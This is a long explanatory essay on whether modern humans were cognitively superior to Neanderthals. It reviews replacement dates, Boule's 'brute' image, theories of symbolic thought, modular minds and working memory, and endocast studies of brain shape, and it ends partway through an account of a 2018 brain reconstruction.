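# Whether modern humans had a cognitive advantage over Neanderthals

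## Neanderthals, their replacement and what a cognitive advantage would mean

Neanderthals (*Homo neanderthalensis*) were humans who lived in Europe and in western and central Asia for some 300,000 years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Their line split from the line of living people roughly 600,000 years ago, though genetic estimates vary considerably. The other line evolved in Africa into *Homo sapiens*, or modern humans, which includes everyone alive today and the early populations that met Neanderthals. Some researchers classify Neanderthals as a population of *Homo sapiens*, but the separate species name is more common.

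Neanderthals were stocky people with wide chests, short limbs and heavy brow ridges. The average man was about 165 centimetres tall and weighed 75 kilograms. Their long, low skulls held large brains, about 1,640 cubic centimetres in men and 1,460 in women, which is above the average for any living population. Ralph Holloway, who studies fossil brains at Columbia University, says in Scientific American's *Reading Neandertal Minds* that Neanderthal brains were a little flatter than those of modern humans but just as big, and in many cases bigger. The case that modern humans were cleverer therefore has to rest on the brain's shape and inner organisation, on genes, or on what the two groups left behind, and not on brain size.

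Neanderthals left behind mostly stone. Archaeologists use "Middle Palaeolithic" for the period and toolkits of Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia, from roughly 300,000 to 40,000 years ago. The typical Neanderthal toolkit, rich in points and scrapers, is called the Mousterian. The African counterpart of the Middle Palaeolithic is the Middle Stone Age. The Upper Palaeolithic began in Eurasia between about 50,000 and 45,000 years ago, and modern humans made most of its toolkits, ornaments and art. These names classify objects rather than their makers, so archaeologists still have to determine who made the objects at each site.

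### The replacement

"Replacement" here means that Neanderthals vanished as a separate population while modern humans came to occupy their range. This is hard to date because radiocarbon dating measures the carbon-14 left in a bone or a piece of charcoal, and after about 50,000 years so little remains that a trace of younger carbon can make a sample look thousands of years too young. In *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance*, Higham and colleagues (2014) applied improved radiocarbon methods to 40 sites between Russia and Spain, then modelled the dates statistically to estimate when Neanderthal toolkits last appeared. They found that the Mousterian toolkit had ended across Europe by some point between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago. Comparing this with the earliest modern human sites then dated in Europe, they estimated that the two groups overlapped for 2,600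 to 5,400 years. Both ranges have a 95.4 percent probability.

That overlap is for Europe as a whole. Neanderthals disappeared at different times in different regions, and in any one valley the two groups may have coexisted much more briefly, or never met. Higham and colleagues treated Mousterian tools as evidence of Neanderthals and Uluzzian tools, found in Italy and Greece, as evidence of modern humans, so the estimate also depends on whether those groups made them. Any older modern human site in Europe would lengthen the estimated overlap.

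Modern humans and Neanderthals had children together. Smithsonian Magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals?* dates the start of the interbreeding that left Neanderthal DNA in living people to roughly 50,500 years ago. That DNA makes up about 1.7 percent of European genomes, 1.8 percent of Asian genomes and close to 0.5 percent of African genomes. So some Neanderthals have descendants today, and Neanderthals disappeared partly because they were absorbed into a larger population.

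Recent genetic work makes it less clear that Neanderthals were already in decline. *What Killed the Neanderthals?* (Kuta, 2026) describes research which found that Neanderthal numbers shrank as the climate cooled, and that most of those who lived between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago came from a single lineage and had very similar DNA. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) reports on 27 individuals from the Meuse Basin in Belgium and France, who lived between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago and whose DNA shows almost no mating between first cousins or closer relatives. Both findings can be true, because a population can descend from a few ancestors many generations back while its members still rarely have children with their cousins. But the Meuse Neanderthals do not look like a group collapsing from inbreeding shortly before Neanderthals disappeared, and Benjamin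 Peter, one of the geneticists who studied them, says they do "not seem to be dying out".

There are many proposed explanations for the replacement. The introduction to *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy* (2018) lists differences in coping with a changing climate, technology, social organisation, diet and language, as well as cannibalism and assimilation through interbreeding. A cognitive advantage in modern humans could underlie several of these explanations, or none.

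### The image of the brute

The idea that Neanderthals were stupid dates from the naming of the species. Labourers clearing a cave in Germany's Neander Valley found the first recognised skeleton in 1856. Seven years later William King, a professor of geology in Galway, proposed the name *Homo neanderthalensis* after studying a cast of the skullcap. Walker, Clinnick and White (2021) recount in *We Are Not Alone* that King acknowledged the brain's large size but likened the skull's shape to an infant chimpanzee's, and concluded that the thoughts inside it "never soared above those of the brute". Thomas Huxley, the leading British defender of Darwin, looked at a cast of the same bone and thought the size of the brain mattered more than the ape-like outline. He wrote that one could arrange living people's skulls in a series running by tiny steps from the Neanderthal form to the ordinary one.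 According to Peeters and Zwart (2026), the view of Neanderthals as "brutes" nevertheless prevailed for about a hundred years, and Europeans applied the same word to living peoples they considered savage. Madison (2020), in *Characterized by Darkness*, also traces the image to these first analyses and to the racial attitudes of the time.

The French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule is blamed more often. His *L'Homme fossile de La Chapelle-aux-Saints* (1911) described the most complete Neanderthal skeleton then available, which three priests had dug up in a small cave in south-western France in 1908. Boule placed it in a separate species with more ape-like features than any living people, and reconstructed it with a slouch. *Possible vertebral brucellosis infection in a Neanderthal* (Rothschild and Haeusler, 2021) explains why the specimen was a poor guide to posture: the man was probably over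 60, with advanced arthritis in his spine and hip, and many of his vertebrae had lost their front edges. Boule rebuilt the missing parts in plasticine and in one place joined the arch of one vertebra to the body of another. *Morphology, pathology, and the vertebral posture of the La Chapelle-aux-Saints Neandertal* (Haeusler, Trinkaus and colleagues, 2019) reconstructed the spine again and concluded that the man stood upright much as living people do. Readers may have taken the slouch for a sign of dullness, but Boule had other grounds for his low opinion of the Neanderthal mind, and correcting the posture does not address them.

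One of them appears in the introduction to the 1911 monograph. Boule writes there that the later Ice Age people of Cro-Magnon and similar sites, who were modern humans, had brains that were highly developed in the "noblest" parts, and that their tools and art show the same superiority. This reasoning implies that a people without art had a lesser brain.

### Capacity and performance

Boule's inference from art to brain is still tempting, but it confuses capacity, which is what a mind is able to do, with performance, which is what a population actually did and left traces of. Recent peoples show how much the two can differ. In the early nineteenth century, Inuit hunters in the Arctic had kayaks, sledges, tailored fur clothing and harpoons with detachable heads, while Aboriginal Tasmanians had a small set of simple tools made of stone, wood and fibre. A Tasmanian baby brought up among Inuit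 would have learned to build a kayak, though an archaeologist who knew only the tools might rank the two peoples' minds. The tools differed because the Inuit had a harsher climate to survive and knowledge that many generations had built up and passed on.

Similar achievements are also weak evidence of equal ability. If two groups both made string, both had the abilities it requires, but one may still have learned faster or planned further ahead in ways that making string does not require. A difficult achievement is good evidence that a group had the capacity for it. Finding no such achievement is a poor reason to conclude that the capacity was missing, especially after 40,000 years in which most wood, hide and fibre has rotted away.

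A cognitive advantage, in the strict sense, is a difference in capacity: a higher average inborn ability for thought, such as memory, planning, language or learning. Better tools and more accumulated knowledge are advantages too, and perhaps decisive ones, but a people can have them without being any cleverer. Much writing on Neanderthals slides between three questions that need separate answers:

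- Did Neanderthals and modern humans differ in inborn capacity?
- Did they differ in what they did?
- Did either difference cause the replacement?

Almost any combination of answers to these questions is possible. Amanda Henry, who studies ancient diets, describes one in Scientific American. Modern humans in Africa were more numerous than Neanderthals and would have run short of easy game, so they would have had to invent tools for getting other food. When some of them later moved into Eurasia, they brought those tools and got more out of the land than the people already there. On this account, a difference in behaviour helped cause the replacement, but modern humans need not have had better brains. It is equally possible that Neanderthals were a little less able on average and vanished for an unrelated reason, such as low numbers.

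To infer cognitive ability from objects, archaeologists have relied mainly on evidence of symbolic behaviour, which means making or using things that stand for something by shared convention. A wedding ring, unlike a fur cloak, serves its purpose only because other people know what it means. Someone who makes badges, ornaments or signs of this kind must be able to hold an abstract idea and count on others to grasp it. Many researchers regard this as close to what language requires, so even a pierced shell or a few scratched lines can be important evidence. But the convention does not survive with the object, and an eagle's claw that someone wore because it was handsome looks the same in the ground as one that marked its wearer's clan.

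### How large a difference

A claim that modern humans were cleverer than Neanderthals also needs to include the size of the difference. People within any group differ from one another, so a difference between two groups is a difference between their averages. Its importance depends on how much the members of each group vary around their own average. The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread. On the usual scale for intelligence tests, one SD is 15 points, and when scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average.

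Suppose two groups have the same spread and their averages differ by 0.2 SD, or 3 points on such a test. About 58 percent of the higher group would score above the lower group's average, compared with 50 percent if there were no gap. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the higher group would score higher about 56 percent of the time. Nobody would notice a gap this small by talking to people. With a gap of 1 SD, the two figures rise to 84 and 76 percent. With a gap of 2 SDs, they rise to 98 and 92 percent, and the groups would seem different to almost anyone who met them. There are no test scores for Neanderthals. Researchers can measure gaps in SDs directly for skulls and estimated brain volumes, but they would then have to infer a gap in ability, and the volume of a brain region is only weakly related to ability.

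Researchers today disagree mostly about the size of the gap. Some expect a marked one. The geneticist John Blangero, who estimated the effects of Neanderthal gene variants from living people who carry them, told Scientific American that Neanderthals were "almost certainly less cognitively adept". A marked gap might be a difference in averages of about one standard deviation or more, or it might be the lack of a particular faculty, which is hard to express in standard deviations.

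Naomichi Ogihara, a biomechanics researcher at the University of Tokyo and a co-author of the 2018 brain reconstruction, argues that even a slight average difference in cognition could matter over many generations, and that a complete account of the replacement has to include one (Scientific American, *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*, 2026). The archaeologists Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks, however, reviewed the excavated record in 2014 and found no good support for the idea that Neanderthals were inferior. Tom Schoenemann, an anthropologist at Indiana University and lead author of the brain study *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* (2026), doubts that anyone would detect a difference if Neanderthals were alive now.

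Ogihara and Schoenemann disagree less than headlines about clever or stupid Neanderthals suggest. Schoenemann allows that a very subtle cognitive difference may have existed. Both also think that interbreeding with a much larger population explains a good part of why Neanderthals disappeared as a separate group. They disagree about whether a cognitive gap too small to notice in conversation could still have helped decide which population survived.

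Researchers' motives also matter in this dispute. Peeters and Zwart (2020), in *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark*, argue that researchers keep looking for some minimal difference because they want to keep humans unique, and move the line each time Neanderthals are found to have crossed it. Sahlins (2026), in *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties*, finds that theories of the extinction reflect the fears of their period. These warnings are fair, but a difference could exist even if researchers want to find one. The warnings also apply to both sides, since Peeters and Zwart themselves mention a growing "collective guilt" about past slights to Neanderthals, which could lead people to overrate them.

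The evidence can also test for a marked gap much better than it can distinguish a small gap from none. If Neanderthals regularly did something that a theory says they could not do, that is strong evidence against the theory. But a difference of 0.2 SD would leave nearly every skill within reach of both groups, and a craft needs only some capable makers and others who can learn from them, so no single tool or ornament could reveal such a small difference.

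## Theories of what Neanderthal minds lacked

Most researchers who argue that modern humans had a marked cognitive advantage propose that Neanderthals lacked a specific faculty. These proposals are easier to test than Boule's general impression of a lesser brain, because a specific faculty should leave specific traces. Four accounts have shaped the debate since the 1990s. Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford, proposes that a late genetic change altered the modern human brain. Ian Tattersall of the American Museum of Natural History thinks that only modern humans came to think in symbols. The archaeologist Steven Mithen argues that Neanderthals kept different kinds of knowledge separate. Thomas Wynn and Frederick Coolidge, an archaeologist and a psychologist at the University of Colorado, suggest that Neanderthals had a somewhat smaller working memory.

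### A new brain, or a new use for an old one

Klein points out that people with more or less modern skeletons lived in Africa over 100,000 years ago, but for tens of thousands of years they left behind much the same kinds of things as Neanderthals did. Klein (1995), in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, argues that anatomy and behaviour both changed slowly until about 50,000 years ago, when behaviour began to change fast while anatomy hardly changed. He thinks the simplest explanation is a change in the brain that gave people their present ability to innovate. Since brains had reached their modern size long before, the change had to be in their organisation. By 2000 Klein was attributing it to "a selectively advantageous genetic mutation" (reprinted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture*, 2006).

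The theory predicts that tools became more standardised, changed faster and differed more between regions. It also predicts that people began to shape bone and ivory into points and needles, carry good stone over hundreds of kilometres, fish, make undeniable art and live at higher densities. All these changes should begin in Africa and spread outwards. The dates available in 1995 fitted reasonably well. Ostrich eggshell beads appeared in Kenya by 46,000 years ago, and similar signs appeared in south-eastern Europe by about 43,000 years ago and in western Europe two or three thousand years later.

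Klein acknowledged two findings that could count against his theory. At Katanda, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, excavators had found barbed bone points and signs of fishing that seemed to be at least 90,000 years old. If the dates were right, he wrote, modern behaviour may have appeared together with modern anatomy. The second finding was the Châtelperronian, which he called "a major puzzle". This toolkit from France and northern Spain mixes Middle and Upper Palaeolithic types, and at the Grotte du Renne, south-east of Paris, it lay with bone tools, pendants and teeth that looked Neanderthal. Klein was tempted to think that Neanderthals had copied newly arrived modern humans, but he recognised that if they could imitate modern behaviour, they were not biologically incapable of it.

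The proposed change in the brain is harder to check than the objects, since skulls preserve little of how a brain was organised. Klein hoped that geneticists would find and date the genes behind modern thought and speech, and Stanford Magazine's *RED ALL OVER* reported an early candidate, FOXP2, as support for him. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* notes that the human version of that gene was later found in Neanderthals too. Klein also assumed in 1995 that the two groups hardly interbred, and suggested that a gulf in behaviour might have kept them apart, but living people carry Neanderthal DNA, which shows that it did not. A late mutation remains possible, but there is less reason to think that the two groups could not understand each other.

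Tattersall agrees that behaviour changed abruptly but doubts that a late mutation caused the change, because the mutation would have had to spread extremely fast through a species that already occupied much of Africa, and there is no independent sign of one population of modern humans replacing the others. Tattersall (2006), in *Karl Pribram, the James Arthur Lectures, and What Makes Us Human*, proposes that the necessary brain structure arose along with the modern skeleton, more than 150,000 years ago, and lay unused until a cultural event, probably the invention of language, brought it into use. Similarly, people 10,000 years ago had brains that could have learned to read, but nobody had invented writing.

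On this view, Neanderthals never had the structure, so no invention could have released it. Tattersall credits them with large brains, burial of the dead, probable care for disadvantaged members of their groups and great skill in working stone. But he thinks they lacked the habit of breaking the world into symbols and recombining these in the mind, which is how people imagine things being otherwise. He accepts cave paintings, figurines, notations and musical instruments as evidence of this habit, but not blades, ground pigment, shellfish gathering or long-distance exchange, because a clever but non-symbolic mind could manage those. Refuting Tattersall would require Neanderthal objects with a clear shared meaning from before modern humans arrived nearby. That is a demanding test because shared meaning does not survive in the ground.

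### Minds in compartments

Mithen's theory borrows from psychology the idea of a mental module, a mechanism specialised for one kind of problem and closed off from the rest of the mind. In *The Prehistory of the Mind*, a review in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gives the example of a module for working out what other people are thinking, whose methods would be no use for balancing a chequebook.

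Mithen (1996) argues that early humans, including Neanderthals, kept their social thinking relatively isolated from their thinking about nature and about objects. He compares this mind to a cathedral with separate chapels. In his account, Neanderthals had a well-furnished chapel for social life, another for plants and animals, and a third for making things, but could not carry knowledge from one to another. The last redesign of the mind came when "the doors and windows were inserted in the chapel walls" (quoted in *Ancestral thoughts*, Times Higher Education). Mithen calls the result cognitive fluidity and sees it in the archaeological record from about 50,000 years ago.

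If Mithen is right, Neanderthals should have been excellent within each domain and poor at anything that combined two. A pendant that marks its wearer's family combines craft with social knowledge. A carving of a creature half human and half lion combines knowledge of people with knowledge of animals. A weapon designed around the habits of one kind of prey combines toolmaking with natural history. If Neanderthals regularly made such things, Mithen was wrong. Liu disputes the model along these lines in *A cathedral with disconnected chapels*.

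Even ordinary hunting is hard to reconcile with Mithen's theory, because a group bringing down a horse with spears has to think about the weapon, the animal and one another more or less at once. Mithen can answer that the chapels, his term for separate domains of thought, were only relatively isolated, and he accepts that much of living people's thought also stays within its own domain, according to The Independent's *IT'S ALL IN THE MIND*. But then the difference is one of degree, and it is unclear how much interaction between domains the theory can allow.

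Tattersall objects to mental modules because natural selection acts on whole individuals and cannot pick out one feature for improvement. This argument seems too broad, since eyes and teeth also belong to whole individuals and selection has shaped both. *Why Neanderthals hate poetry*, a critical notice of Mithen's book, makes a better objection. Mithen takes his modules from psychology and uses them to interpret the artefacts, so the artefacts cannot also serve as evidence for the modules.

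### Working memory, a snare and a stone core

In *The expert Neandertal mind*, Wynn and Coolidge (2004) propose a much smaller difference. They argue that it cannot have been dramatic, since Neanderthals held their own against modern humans for thousands of years. They infer some difference because the two groups had similar technology and were in contact for a long time, yet neither fully adopted the other's way of life. This second argument is weak, because the overlap in any one region may have been brief, and neighbouring peoples in recent times have also kept their own customs for generations.

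Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds and do something with it despite distraction. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 in their head might work out that ten sixes are 60, remember the 60 while working out that seven sixes are 42, and then add the two. In the standard model, which the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch introduced in 1974, a "central executive" directs attention and suppresses habitual responses. It draws on one short-term store for speech sounds and another for images and locations. Baddeley later added a buffer that combines information from these stores with material from long-term memory. People with a larger working memory tend to be better at solving unfamiliar problems.

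Coolidge and Wynn (2005), in *Working Memory, its Executive Functions, and the Emergence of Modern Thinking*, suggest that a mutation between about 130,000 and 60,000 years ago altered networks in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. It may have raised working memory generally, or only enlarged the store for speech sounds, which would have made longer and more complex sentences possible. In support, they cite twin studies that attribute between 43 and 77 percent of the variation in different measures of working memory and planning to genes. These figures make it plausible that a mutation could raise working memory, but they describe differences among living people, so they don't show whether Neanderthals had less of it.

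A snare shows what the extra capacity might be for. Suppose a hunter thinks of hanging a noose on a path that hares use, and coming back in two days. Nobody keeps a snare in working memory for two days. Its location goes into long-term memory, like the place where one parked a car. The load comes while the hunter is making the plan:

- The hunter has to picture an absent hare running down the path at dusk, and keep that picture in mind while judging how high to hang the noose.
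- There may be berries to pick or tracks to follow right now, and the hunter has to put them aside for meat that may never come.
- This path has to be weighed against another one by the stream, which has fewer hares but lies on the way to the next camp.
- The return visit has to fit in with everything else planned for that day, and come before a fox finds the hare.

The hunter has to keep each consideration in mind while working on the others. Someone who loses track of one may make a good snare but set it where nobody will pass again to check it.

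For this reason Wynn and Coolidge (2010), in *Beyond Symbolism and Language*, look for fixed devices such as traps and fish weirs (which archaeologists call "facilities"), reliable technical gear, memory aids such as tallies, and foraging managed over months or years. In Western Australia, for example, a hunter burns a tract of land so that fresh growth will draw game, then leaves it alone for more than a decade. Wynn and Coolidge find good evidence for these practices only late in prehistory.

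Stone-knapping might seem just as demanding. In the Levallois technique, which both Neanderthals and early modern humans used, the knapper first shapes a block of stone, called a core, so that one face is more convex than the other. The knapper then prepares a spot on the edge and hits it to strike off a flake whose shape the earlier work has largely determined. Very few archaeologists can do this, although most can explain how it is done.

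Wynn and Coolidge nevertheless think that the knapper's skill depends mainly on long-term memory, and they compare it to chess. A master who glances at a position from a real game can recall the whole board, even after a distraction, by recognising familiar patterns such as the Sicilian Defence, which each cover many pieces. When the pieces are placed at random, the master does only slightly better than average. In the same way, a knapper with years of practice would recognise the ridges and curves of a core and remember what had worked on them before. The core also shows the work done so far, so a knapper who looks away can look back and see what to do next. The snare-setter has no comparable visual guide, because he or she must think about a hare and a fox that are not present and about the day after tomorrow.

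This kind of expertise is flexible. Archaeologists refitted the pieces of a core more than 190,000 years old from Maastricht-Belvédère in the Netherlands, and traced how its maker struck nine Levallois flakes in seven phases. The knapper sometimes prepared the core for a single flake and sometimes for several, and adjusted the plan as the core shrank. Wynn and Coolidge conclude that Neanderthals matched modern humans in this sort of skill, but expect that they lacked deliberate experimentation. If so, Neanderthal crafts should have adapted to local stone and drifted over the generations, but rarely changed by design. Wynn said in Science News' *In the Neandertal Mind* that Neanderthals sometimes innovated but "didn't reflect on innovations and rapidly improve on them".

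Experiments give this theory some support. Living people with a low working memory span have more trouble when an old habit competes with a new goal, and Wynn and Coolidge suggest that Neanderthals may have found it hard to change familiar ways of making tools for the same reason. But people with low spans still learn new methods and sometimes invent them. Slips in a laboratory task are weak evidence that limited working memory kept toolkits similar for many thousands of years, particularly since small populations have fewer inventors anyway.

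This account is more believable than Klein's or Mithen's partly because it proposes such a small difference, but that also makes it very hard to refute. Evidence that Neanderthals invented new procedures on purpose, or planned across seasons, would count against it but could not rule it out.

### When an object requires a capacity

All four accounts rely on inferring mental capacities from archaeological remains, and Wynn and Coolidge (2010) set out rules for doing this. The capacity must be one that cognitive scientists recognise, which excludes vague terms such as "abstract thinking". It must be necessary for a particular activity, and that activity must be necessary to explain the remains. Archaeologists must also prefer a simpler explanation wherever one is sufficient.

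Few arguments that infer mental abilities from artifacts justify every step. Wynn and Coolidge give the example of 77,000-year-old pierced shells from Blombos Cave in South Africa, which their finders took as evidence of fully grammatical language. The linguist Rudolf Botha pointed out that this conclusion requires three separate arguments: that the shells were beads, that the beads were symbols, and that such symbols required grammar. In Botha's view, the finders had established only the first. Wynn and Coolidge think later work has established the second and perhaps begun to establish the third.

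The second rule is harder to apply when people act from habit or copy others. A child who learns to set snares on hare paths and check them every other morning is following a routine, which needs little of the planning that went into the first snare. So a snare would be good evidence that somebody once planned it, but would reveal little about how well later users could plan. Similarly, a Neanderthal who copied a neighbour's pendant may have liked how it looked without knowing what it meant.

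If Neanderthals copied a difficult craft, their work still shows that they had the dexterity, patience and memory to perform it, but it is no longer evidence of invention or shared meaning. Habit is also a poor explanation where a maker dealt with something unforeseen, such as a flaw in the stone, or where the steps had to follow an order that the material didn't indicate.

Wynn and Coolidge admit that preferring simple explanations risks underestimating ability. The preference is reasonable when deciding whether an object demonstrates a capacity, but theories of what Neanderthals lacked need evidence of absence. Wynn and Coolidge complain that archaeologists rely too often on the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and their complaint is fair where traces should have survived. Carved ivory lasts, so its rarity at Neanderthal sites is some evidence that Neanderthals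 seldom made it, but the lack of Neanderthal snares is almost no evidence that they didn't use them, because nooses of sinew or plant fibre almost never survive.

### The same standard for early modern humans

Modern humans who lived in the Levant about 90,000 years ago also fail these tests. They made stone tools just like those of Neanderthals and left little or no sign of symbolic behaviour. If such a record shows that Neanderthals lacked modern minds, then so did these people, although their skeletons were much like those of living people.

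Klein accepts that the earliest modern humans in Africa were, in his words, "cognitively human, but not cognitively modern". His position is consistent, but it depends on a sudden change having taken place about 50,000 years ago. The archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) that there was no such change, because the supposed novelties appeared in Africa one by one, tens of thousands of years earlier. Klein had already set a strict standard for such early finds. In another passage that MIT OpenCourseWare reprints, he would accept early art only if it came in fairly large numbers, with clear patterning, from deep and sealed layers. This standard guards against objects that have slipped down from younger layers, but it also excludes almost anything that a small population would have made only occasionally.

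Tattersall replies that early modern humans had the capacity but had not yet begun to use it. Wynn and Coolidge allow for a similar delay, in which the inherited change came early but had its effects only once populations had grown or knowledge had accumulated. Such a delay is quite plausible. A book review in American Scientist calls the contrary assumption, that language must have transformed behaviour as soon as it appeared, the "Fallacy of Instant Consequences".

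If a capacity could lie unused for tens of thousands of years in modern humans, it could have lain unused in Neanderthals too. An archaeological record with little art therefore cannot show that Neanderthals had lesser minds unless it also shows that early modern humans did. To defend his view, Tattersall would need separate evidence, from fossils or genes, that the brain changed when the modern skeleton appeared. Modern humans did eventually fill their camps with art, and Neanderthals, as far as anyone knows, never did, but Neanderthals disappeared not long after such art became common anywhere.

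### Small groups and sparse art

Neanderthal art may be sparse for social reasons, as Larissa Straffon and Claudio Tennie propose in *Art Beyond Cognition* (2025), which Cambridge University Press' *Rethinking Neanderthal Art* (2025) summarises. They point out that Neanderthals and early modern humans did similar things with pigments, ornaments and engraved lines, and that the clearest difference is how often they did them. In their explanation, ornaments show others who the wearer is, which is unnecessary in a band of twenty relatives who all know each other. Ornaments become useful when people regularly meet strangers, and distinctive regional styles become useful when there are many groups to tell apart.

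Neanderthals seem to have lived in small, scattered groups that rarely dealt with outsiders. A Neanderthal might still have strung a shell or scratched a bone, but few others would have seen the result and fewer would have had a reason to make another, so each maker would more or less have started afresh. As populations of modern humans grew and met more often, people copied and elaborated one another's ornaments, and local traditions formed. The same reasoning would also explain the patchy record of ornaments among early modern humans in Africa, so Straffon and Tennie avoid the choice that Klein and Tattersall face.

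Straffon and Tennie argue that the art can be explained without unequal minds, but they do not claim to have shown that the two groups' minds were equal. Their explanation also works better for badges than for some other items on Klein's list, such as shaped bone tools, which are useful even to people who never meet a stranger. And group size may itself depend on ability, because people who were slightly better at getting food could have lived in larger numbers. Straffon and Tennie suggest looking at modern human populations that became isolated, with Tasmania as one possible case. If shared styles of art faded there as contact with other groups ended, small numbers and isolation would be enough to produce a record like the Neanderthals', even among modern humans.

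## What skulls, throat bones and ear bones show

Skulls offer evidence about the mind that does not depend on what people made or what later rotted away. Tattersall's theory of a better but unused modern brain depends on such evidence. An expert can usually tell a Neanderthal skull from a modern human one at a glance, but it is much harder to say whether the differences have anything to do with thinking.

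### What an endocast records

Brain tissue decays soon after death, and nobody has found a preserved Neanderthal brain, so researchers study endocasts instead. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) defines these as the casts that the brain and its surrounding tissues create on the inside of the skull. A child's skull consists of separate plates that the growing brain pushes outwards, so the inner surface of the adult braincase follows the brain's outline.

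Casts of the inside of a skull occasionally form naturally. At Gánovce in Slovakia, mineral-rich spring water filled a Neanderthal braincase and hardened into a stone cast, which was found in 1926. Anatomists used to make casts by pouring plaster or latex into skulls. Today they scan the skull with CT, which takes X-ray images in thin slices. Software traces the boundary between bone and empty space in each slice and joins the outlines into a three-dimensional model. Where bone is missing, researchers copy the shape from the other side of the skull or from another fossil.

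Membranes, fluid and blood vessels lie between the brain and the bone, so the brain's folds leave only faint marks. An endocast shows the brain's volume, its proportions and where it bulged, but not how many nerve cells it had, how they connected, or how large any structure deep inside was. Even on the surface, anatomists can rarely tell from a fossil where one functional area stopped and the next began.

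### The rounding of the modern braincase

Neanderthal endocasts are long and low, while those of living people are nearly round. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018), Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared endocasts of 20 fossil modern humans from different periods to find out when the round shape appeared. The oldest, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Their volumes fall within the range of living people, but their shape is elongated. The shape gradually became rounder and reached the present range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

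Neither Klein's theory nor Tattersall's fits these dates well. A slow change over 200,000 years or more does not look like the result of one mutation about 50,000 years ago, although the last stage of the change falls in the right period for Klein. Tattersall's theory requires the decisive change to have come with the modern skeleton, but by Neubauer's dates most of the rounding came later.

But the rounding may not reflect a change in the brain. The brain almost stops growing by the time a child's first permanent molars are fully in place, while the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood. In *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens* (2022), Christoph Zollikofer and colleagues used this difference to separate the two influences on the braincase's shape. They examined modern human children and adults from Herto in Ethiopia, who lived about 160,000 years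 ago, and from Qafzeh and Skhul in Israel. The children's endocasts had much the same shape as those of living children, and only the adults' differed. They concluded that the brain had changed little in 200,000 years, and that large faces had stretched the adult braincases. This would fit Tattersall's view better, because the brain's outer form would then be about as old as the modern skeleton.

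Faces explain the difference between modern humans and Neanderthals less completely, because that difference appears very early in life. Gunz and colleagues argued in 2010 that the two groups' brains looked alike at birth and diverged during the first year, when a modern infant's braincase becomes round and its brain is forming connections quickly. Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Neanderthal Brain Development* (2016) describes a later study in which Zollikofer's team examined 15 Neanderthal braincases, from newborn to adult, and found that their shape already differed from that of modern humans at birth. If that is right, the two groups' brains grew in similar ways from different starting shapes, and no special phase of forming connections in infancy separates them.

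Gunz and the geneticist Simon Fisher also looked for the biology behind the round shape. Their team reduced the difference between Neanderthal and modern endocasts to a single "globularity score" and calculated it for several thousand living adults from brain scans. Living people vary in roundness, but all of them are clearly distinct from Neanderthals. The team then checked about 4,500 of these people for fragments of Neanderthal DNA. People with certain fragments on two chromosomes tended to have very slightly less round brains. These fragments led the team to genes that help nerve cells form and help insulate the fibres between them.

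Such genes could affect thought, but the study did not test whether they do. Fisher and Gunz (2018), in *Frequently asked questions*, a guide to their results, write that there is no reason to expect a straightforward link between overall brain shape and behaviour. They say their findings do not imply that modern humans were smarter. Roundness is useful to them mainly as a clear difference they can measure in both fossils and living people.

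### Eye sockets and what was left of the brain

In *New insights into differences in brain organization between Neanderthals and anatomically modern humans*, Eiluned Pearce, Chris Stringer and Robin Dunbar (2013) proposed that two brains of equal size may have different amounts of tissue available for social life if one has to serve larger eyes and a larger body.

Pearce's team compared the skulls of 32 modern humans and 13 Neanderthals, between 27,000 and 75,000 years old. Among the Neanderthals whose eye sockets could be measured, the sockets were on average about 6 millimetres taller than those of the modern humans. Larger sockets suggest larger eyes, perhaps an adaptation to the dim light of northern winters. In primates, larger eyes go with a larger visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that processes vision. Heavier bodies also need more brain tissue. When the team adjusted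 for eye size and body size, the Neanderthals had less brain left over than modern humans of the same period.

The last part of the argument draws on Dunbar's earlier finding that primates with a larger neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, live in larger groups. By this reasoning, Neanderthals had less neocortex to spare and so would have kept up fewer relationships, leaving them with fewer distant friends to turn to in a bad year and fewer people to learn new techniques from.

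The first step of this argument has some independent support. In the brain reconstructions published in 2018, Neanderthals also had a larger occipital region, which contains the visual cortex. (The inheritance is not simple, since living people who carry a particular Neanderthal variant of the gene DAAM1 have smaller occipital lobes, according to National Geographic's *The Surprising Upside of Having a Little Neanderthal DNA* (2026).) But the same reconstructions showed no difference in the frontal regions, so it is not obvious that the larger visual areas left less room for those most involved in planning and judgement.

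The evidence for inferring group size from eye sockets is much weaker. *Assessing eye orbits as predictors of Neandertal group size* (Traynor, Gurtov and colleagues, 2015) tested the link in 18 living primate species and found that those with relatively large eye sockets tended, if anything, to live in larger groups. A National Geographic article on brain layout and social ability raises another objection, based on studies of brain injury. These show that people can often carry out the same behaviour through different neural routes, so Neanderthals may have managed the same social life as living people with differently arranged brains. Neanderthals seem to have lived in small groups, but sparse populations and scarce food could explain that equally well.

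### Rebuilding eight brains

*Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, by Takanori Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to measure the parts of a Neanderthal brain. They used four Neanderthal skulls and four skulls of early modern humans. Two of the modern human skulls, Qafzeh 9 and Skhul 5 from Israel, are at least about 90,000 years old. The other two, Mladeč 1 from the Czech Republic and Cro-Magnon 1 from France, are younger than the last Neanderthals.

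The team made a digital endocast of each fossil. They then took brain scans of 1,185 living people and separated the brain in each scan from the fluid around it. Brain and fluid together fill the braincase, so each scan gave them both a virtual endocast and the shape of the brain inside it. From these they calculated an average brain inside an average endocast.

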